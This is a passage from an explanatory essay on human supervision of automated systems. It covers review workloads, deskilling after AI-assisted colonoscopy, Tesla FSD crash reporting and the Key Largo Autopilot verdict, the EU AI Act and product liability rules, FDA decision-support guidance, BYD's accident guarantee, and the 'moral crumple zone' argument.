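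The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't prove that the public is worse off. Useful approvals may also have tripled, with less harm for each benefit. Patients cured by the extra drugs have clearly gained, though that doesn't help anyone harmed by the others. The argument is more convincing when the extra applications bring little benefit, for example if people file more patents mainly because drafting has become cheap. To keep harmful approvals at 20, the agency would have to cut its error rate to a third of the original.

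It would have to do this while handling three times the work. *Flow-by-Flow* states the condition as

$$V \times L \le C$$

where $V$ is the number of submissions in a period, $L$ is the time a proper review takes, and $C$ is the reviewers' total time. If 1,000 applications used to get 10 hours each and the agency hires nobody, 3,000 applications will get 3 hours and 20 minutes each. The error rate is then unlikely to halve unless better tools make up for the lost time.

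There is some evidence that rushed reviews are worse. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get less time for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Hiring more reviewers may only delay a shortage of review time. If reviewers have twice the time they need but the work grows by 30% a year, they will run out of time in 2.6 years. Doubling the staff would add another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15%, without hiring anyone, would give them 5 years instead of the original 2.6.

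These figures assume steady growth, which may not last. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, but one month's surge doesn't establish a trend. *Flow-by-Flow* describes its model as theoretical and uncalibrated. It also excludes cases such as AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the hospital controls the caseload.

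The paper proposes capping the hours reviewers spend on submissions each week and carrying unfinished submissions over to the next. An institution would use its records to find the workload at which errors begin to increase, set the cap below that point, and occasionally plant errors to check that reviewers still catch them. The cap protects the quality of each review, but the queue will keep growing if submissions keep increasing. The delay may be tolerable for a patent, but an agency reviewing a drug that would save lives has to count the deaths that occur while the application waits.

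### When people lose the skill to work alone

Regular use of an aid may make people worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this happened at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot polyps. Doctors then used AI for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

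The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, this share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the change to 22.4% (145 of 648) after it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

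The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to point out polyps, but the study can't show that AI caused the drop. It didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else that changed at the same time, such as workload, could be responsible. The study covered 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change and 1,382 from the three months after, 734 of them with AI. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI.

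Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of examinations to build. A change in attention or habits may be a better explanation, and would probably be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then compare how well both groups performed without it.

Until there is better evidence, a hospital can protect itself by regularly measuring how doctors perform without the aid. This matters most where the aid sometimes fails or isn't available. In an invented example, AI raises doctors' detection rate from 28% to 34% when they use it, but their unaided rate falls to 22%. Average detection then improves only if they use AI in more than half of their examinations.

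### What people would do without the system

Refusing to use an imperfect aid can also lead to deaths or waste time, so the fair comparison is with what people would do without it in the same conditions. In the Rimrock crash, where a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (FSD) hit a woman, the driver was struggling with glare too. A driver without FSD might also have hit her, or might have slowed down because they couldn't see.

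To find out which is more likely, researchers would need crash rates in glare for drivers using FSD and for drivers of similar cars without it. Tesla's public safety figures don't provide this comparison, according to a letter from US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They argue, based partly on a Reuters investigation, that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes many milder crashes. They add that Tesla compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and has fewer safety features. Both choices would make FSD look safer than it is.

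A system can also usually be allowed in some conditions and not others. For example, a hypothetical driving system prevents 10 serious crashes a year in clear weather but causes 3 extra ones in poor visibility. Allowing it everywhere prevents 7 crashes overall, banning it prevents none, and allowing it only in clear weather prevents 10. Even if drivers ignored that restriction a third of the time, the system would still prevent 9 crashes overall. The objection is therefore a good argument against banning a system, but not against restricting where it is used.

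Loss of skill complicates the comparison because it lowers people's performance without the aid. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI. That was 2.9 points better than the same doctors' unaided rate at the time, but 3.1 points worse than their unaided rate before AI was introduced. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. But a hospital that compared AI only with its doctors' current unaided work could credit the AI with a gain that only offset a loss the AI had caused. The hospital should also keep a record of how well its doctors performed before they started using AI.

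### Limits to set before release

A company should decide what would make it restrict or withdraw a system before releasing it, because afterwards it will have customers and revenue to lose. For a driving system, the limits could look like this:

| Measure | Narrow the use if | Withdraw the system if |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes per mile, by condition | Some conditions are worse than driving without the system | Ordinary driving is worse too |
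| Time between a warning and the hazard | Drivers have too little time to stop in some conditions | Nobody can keep the system out of those conditions |
| Share of simulated failures that drivers catch | Drivers catch fewer than the company assumed at release | The rate stays too low and the system isn't safe without supervision |
| Time drivers spend looking away | It is too high on some roads or at some speeds | It stays too high after stricter monitoring |

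The last measure matters because some drivers aren't supervising. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* describes an NBC News report that found 43 videos appearing to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that a Tesla hit a patrol car in Fairfield, California, in October 2026 and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged, though investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was active. The videos and the crash don't show how often drivers fail to supervise, but Tesla could estimate it from the cabin cameras that monitor drivers' attention.

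Some measures improve when supervision gets worse. In November 2026, Tesla began releasing FSD version 15 to early users. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports Tesla's claim that the update improves the "critical intervention rate" 25-fold. The update also makes driver monitoring less strict in higher-speed profiles. If Tesla's measure counts how often drivers step in, it will improve both when the software makes fewer mistakes and when drivers stop noticing them.

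The update could still be a clear gain. If drivers used to miss more than 4% of critical errors, a 25-fold reduction in those errors would leave fewer uncaught even with nobody watching. Tesla would need to test this separately in glare and fog, because a large average improvement could come mostly from clear weather.

Counting the errors that reviewers report is misleading for the same reason. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 documents, 5% are wrong, and they catch 90% of the errors. They report 45 errors and miss 5. Later they receive 3,000 documents, of which 2.5% are wrong, but they are so busy that they catch only 40% of the errors. They now report 30 and miss 45, so a manager who saw only the reports would think things had improved.

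Missing reports also make a limit much less likely to work. A company might tolerate an average of two serious crashes a quarter and restrict its system if there are six. At the tolerated rate, chance alone would produce six or more in fewer than 2% of quarters. If the true rate triples, the company has a 55% chance of reaching the limit in a quarter. If it hears about only half of the crashes, that chance falls to 8%. Lowering the limit to four reported crashes would raise the chance to 35%, without causing many more false alarms than a limit of six would if every crash were reported.

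The FSD investigation shows how reports can go missing or arrive late. Tesla took seven months to report the fatal crash of November 28, 2023 to NHTSA. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have caused under-reporting. Relying on driver complaints wouldn't have helped, since NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints as a basis for the engineering analysis.

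A narrow definition of a crash can leave some out of a company's safety statistics. According to the senators' letter, Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active within five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over from FSD eight seconds before hitting something, NHTSA would count the crash and Tesla wouldn't. The senators also point out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to be missing from its data.

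Outsiders may not be able to check even the crashes that Tesla reports. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. NHTSA doesn't routinely require companies to report how many miles people drive with these systems, so the public can't turn crash counts into rates. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode.

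A company can make its limits more reliable by deciding in advance how to treat missing data. For example, if a car stops sending data after an impact, the company could count the event as a serious crash until someone confirms otherwise.

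## Who answers for errors under human supervision

The law sometimes sets lower requirements for a system that a person supervises, but it can also place more obligations on the system's maker. After an accident, a court may have to divide the blame between the person who failed to stop the error and the company whose product made it.

### Oversight and accuracy in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and grading students, and systems used as safety components in certain regulated products.

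Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. The system must also be limited to performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, looking for departures from past decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or preparing for an assessment.

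Having a human make the final decision is not enough to qualify a system for the exception from the Act's high-risk category. Software that ranks job applicants wouldn't qualify even if a manager makes every hiring decision, because the ranking affects whom the manager considers, though software that finds duplicate applications probably would. The Act also treats a system with a listed use as high-risk whenever it profiles people.

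The exception for preparatory work is the hardest to apply. A summary of an applicant's file can change the decision by leaving something out, even though it may look like preparation. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). A company that relies on the exception must still document its reasons before releasing the system and register it in an EU database.

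Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

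Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since physicians in the trial described earlier followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of training. Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each person missed, say, 20% of false matches independently of the other, both would miss only 4% of them. But they will probably miss many of the same ones, because a false match that looks right to one person is likely to look right to another.

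Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes the provider state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The Act gives no number, which is sensible because the right figure depends on the use. But a provider could choose a flattering measure, such as the 99% accuracy of the email program whose proposals were mostly wrong. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that human supervisors must catch, so a buyer still has to test its staff to find out how many they will miss.

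Article 9 requires a provider to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and to use other controls for the risks that remain. The provider therefore can't rely on the supervisor alone to catch faults.

These requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. It left Articles 14 and 15 unchanged. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

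The amendment also clarifies when an assistive feature counts as a safety component. A system used only for convenience or for user assistance unrelated to safety doesn't count. A system counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a company can't avoid the rules by calling a dangerous system an assistant. Cars come under separate EU vehicle laws, so Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly to automated parking. The European Parliament and Council expect those laws to include corresponding requirements eventually.

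### Medical software a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. A 2016 law exempted some software that helps professionals make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month, explains the four conditions for this exemption:

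- The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published treatment guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

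Software like the polyp detector in the Polish study would fail the first condition because it analyses images, even though a doctor checks what it finds. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify either.

The last condition makes the exemption depend on whether supervision is possible. The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also identify missing or corrupted patient information. A doctor who sees that the software had no kidney test results, for example, can look for them before accepting a recommended dose.

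Urgent decisions don't meet this condition because the FDA considers the professional unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA also says in its guidance that automation bias increases in such situations. The table shows how urgency changes the FDA's treatment of otherwise similar software.

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules | FDA continues to regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems | Predicts the risk of a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
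| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

The programs on the left each give a single recommendation or estimate. The FDA says it won't enforce its device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add bad options just to produce a list. But the doctor has nothing to compare the recommendation with, so the explanation of its basis matters more.

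The FDA's 2022 guidance put urgent decisions under the third condition, and the new version moves them to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is the same and notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The new placement is at least more logical, because the problem with urgency is that it prevents review.

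Doctors can also run out of time when no single decision is urgent. Suppose a doctor has 30 minutes a day to review 30 recommendations, and each takes 5 minutes to review properly (invented figures). The doctor can review only 6 and would have to accept or reject the other 24 without a proper review. The software could still meet the FDA's condition because each recommendation is reviewable. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability. A test with a realistic workload would show whether doctors do the review that justifies the exemption.

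### A third of the blame for a fatal crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

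In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Insurance Journal reports that McGee had already settled with the victims.

Nobody disputed that McGee was distracted. The argument against Tesla was that its design allowed a distracted driver to keep using Autopilot in a place where it wasn't meant to work. Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* explains the two alleged defects that the judge let the jury consider:

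- Drivers could switch on Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla's instructions warned against using it on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic, but the car didn't prevent this.
- Autopilot did too little to make drivers pay attention. If a driver ignored its warnings, it switched itself off, but the driver could get it back by putting the car in park and then in drive.

McGee had lost access to Autopilot this way 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the victims said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, which Tesla called too speculative. Either way, the car had repeatedly detected that McGee wasn't supervising and had kept letting him use a system that depended on supervision.

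Tesla had a reasonable argument too. McGee had pressed the accelerator himself, in a 45 mph zone, and Tesla said no Level 2 system could have prevented the crash. It also argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". If a company had to pay whenever someone ignored clear instructions, it might withdraw a feature that helps careful drivers.

The verdict may not help injured drivers. According to Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% to blame would collect nothing. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's share of the blame didn't cancel their claim against Tesla.

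Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla in July, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that a company shouldn't be punished when the jury mainly blamed the driver.

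The victims replied in September that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). On November 9, with the appeal still pending, Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla was again blaming McGee's recklessness.

Tesla could also pay less even if the verdict stands. It says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million, according to Michigan Public (2025). The victims say the limit is three times the whole $129 million in compensation, or $387 million, so the $200 million punitive award would stand.

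### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats the driver's share of the blame differently. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, including software such as AI systems. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

If a supervisor's mistake contributes to their own injury, a court may reduce or refuse compensation. If someone else is hurt, the supervisor's share of the fault doesn't reduce the maker's liability to that person, though national law may let the maker recover some of the money from the supervisor.

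If a crash like the one in Key Largo happened in the EU with a car covered by the directive, and a court found the car defective, the maker would owe the bystanders full compensation instead of a third of it. But European courts might value the harm at far less than the Florida jury did, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

The maker also can't rely on its manual having told people to pay attention. The directive's preamble states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. It also says a product's foreseeable uses can include the behaviour of a machine operator who loses concentration. A court may therefore expect an assistive system's design to allow for some lapses by the person supervising it.

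Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Electrek reports that the judge in the Miami case sanctioned Tesla after a researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims didn't exist. Without such data, a bystander may be unable to show what the car detected or when it warned the driver.

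The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It doesn't cover a missed meeting or a damaged reputation on its own. People harmed in those ways have to rely on other laws, as the founder in the German autocomplete case did.

Dividing the blame can weaken a maker's reason to fix a fault. Suppose better driver monitoring costs $20 million and would prevent $45 million of harm to bystanders (invented figures). A maker that pays for all of the harm would avoid paying $45 million by fixing the fault, but one that pays for a third would avoid only $15 million, so leaving the fault would be cheaper.

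Punitive damages can close that gap, but they can also go too far. Tesla's $243 million is about 1.9 times the harm the jury found. That would be the right incentive if companies in Tesla's position paid in only about half of the cases in which they should, but too much if they nearly always paid. Florida law bases punitive damages on a company's conduct rather than on this calculation. Still, the calculation shows that companies can also pay too little, which harms bystanders, and the states' argument about innovation leaves this out.

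### BYD's promise to pay for accidents

BYD, a Chinese carmaker, has voluntarily accepted some of the liability that Tesla is fighting in court. In July 2025, it promised to pay for accidents in China that happen while its cars are parking themselves. In May 2026, it extended the promise to assisted driving in cities, where the car handles junctions and traffic lights.

BYD's 2026 offer covers crash damage, injury payments and legal fees, according to Motoring Research's *BYD will pay up if your self-driving car crashes itself*. It applies only in China, lasts for one year, and is open to people who buy a new car or upgrade to the latest version of God's Eye, the company's driver-assistance software.

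Auto Express' *BYD will pay out if your autonomous car crashes itself* adds that the offer covers "legally liable accidents", and interprets this as accidents in which the driver wasn't breaking the law. If that is right, the offer wouldn't have covered McGee, who was speeding, and it might also exclude drivers who were looking at their phones, which is when a supervised system is most likely to cause an accident. The phrase could instead mean accidents that are legally the BYD driver's fault, so owners would need to check the contract before relying on the offer.

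The promise is easier to justify for parking, where most accidents are cheap, than for city driving, where a single serious injury could cost more than thousands of scraped bumpers. Suppose a million cars each park themselves 300 times a year, with one accident in every 20,000 uses at an average of $1,000 (all invented figures). The maker would pay for 15,000 accidents, or $15 million a year, which is $15 per car. Halving the accident rate would save it $7.5 million a year, giving it a direct reason to improve the system.

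According to BYD's own figures, use of its parking function rose from 21% to 93%. The company's promise to cover parking damage may not have caused the increase, since BYD was also improving the software. The figures also don't show that parking became safer. Drivers who don't have to pay for a scrape may use the system more and watch it less.

A guarantee of this kind makes safety easier to measure, since owners have a reason to report every scrape when the company pays for it. If BYD published its claims and the number of times people used the function, outsiders could calculate an accident rate from more complete reports than the Summon investigation had.

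### Blaming people who couldn't prevent the error

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

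One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators received much of the blame, although an indicator had led them to believe a valve was closed when it was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had given them less practice at flying by hand in the conditions they faced.

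Two of the Summon crashes described earlier, in which users failed to stop cars with snow-covered cameras, could be smaller examples. Tesla could say that the users were in charge, even though its app gave them an incomplete view.

Ben Green makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used in public decisions. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks the promise of oversight then makes matters worse by helping agencies justify using faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

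Suppose an official can overrule software that decides benefit claims, but has 60 cases a day and must write a page of reasons for each disagreement. An eight-hour day leaves 8 minutes per case, including any writing. The official will probably approve nearly all of the software's decisions. When the software wrongly stops someone's payments, the agency can truthfully say a human made the decision.

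Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system. This makes the organisation that benefits from the system responsible for proving that supervision is effective. It would also delay useful systems, and the officials who make the decisions in the meantime may make more mistakes than the software.

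### The case for supervision with real authority

Defenders of oversight can accept much of this evidence but argue that it mainly shows the effects of badly organised supervision. People in the engine-monitoring experiment caught nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only task, and an AI assistant made the reviewers of court paperwork more accurate. Removing human supervisors would let through the errors they do catch, so it may be better to give them more time and information.

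Human supervisors need authority as much as time. A nurse who spots a wrong dose can prevent harm only if the hospital lets them hold the treatment and doesn't punish them if the delay proves unnecessary. Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have authority as well as training. But an employer can grant authority in a policy and still set a daily target that makes it impossible to use, so regulators should look at how long people spend on each case and what happens to those who overrule the system.

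Testing supervisors with planted errors can help determine who should answer for a failure. If trained supervisors catch 90% of planted errors with 10 minutes per case but 30% with 2, an employer that allows only 2 minutes should bear much of the responsibility for the additional missed errors. If supervisors can't catch the errors however long they have, the AI's maker is mainly responsible, or the employer if the maker warned against that use. Blaming supervisors is fair when they had enough time, information and authority but ignored the task.

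McGee had a clear view of the road and a working brake, and he looked away. Tesla's car had recorded 23 occasions on which his supervision failed. A jury could reasonably blame both McGee and Tesla, and the appeal doesn't have to settle whether one-third was exactly the right share for Tesla. A harder case would be a driver who was watching the road when the car made a sudden mistake that left too little time for anyone to brake. Holding that driver responsible because the manual told them to supervise would be a clear example of what Elish describes.
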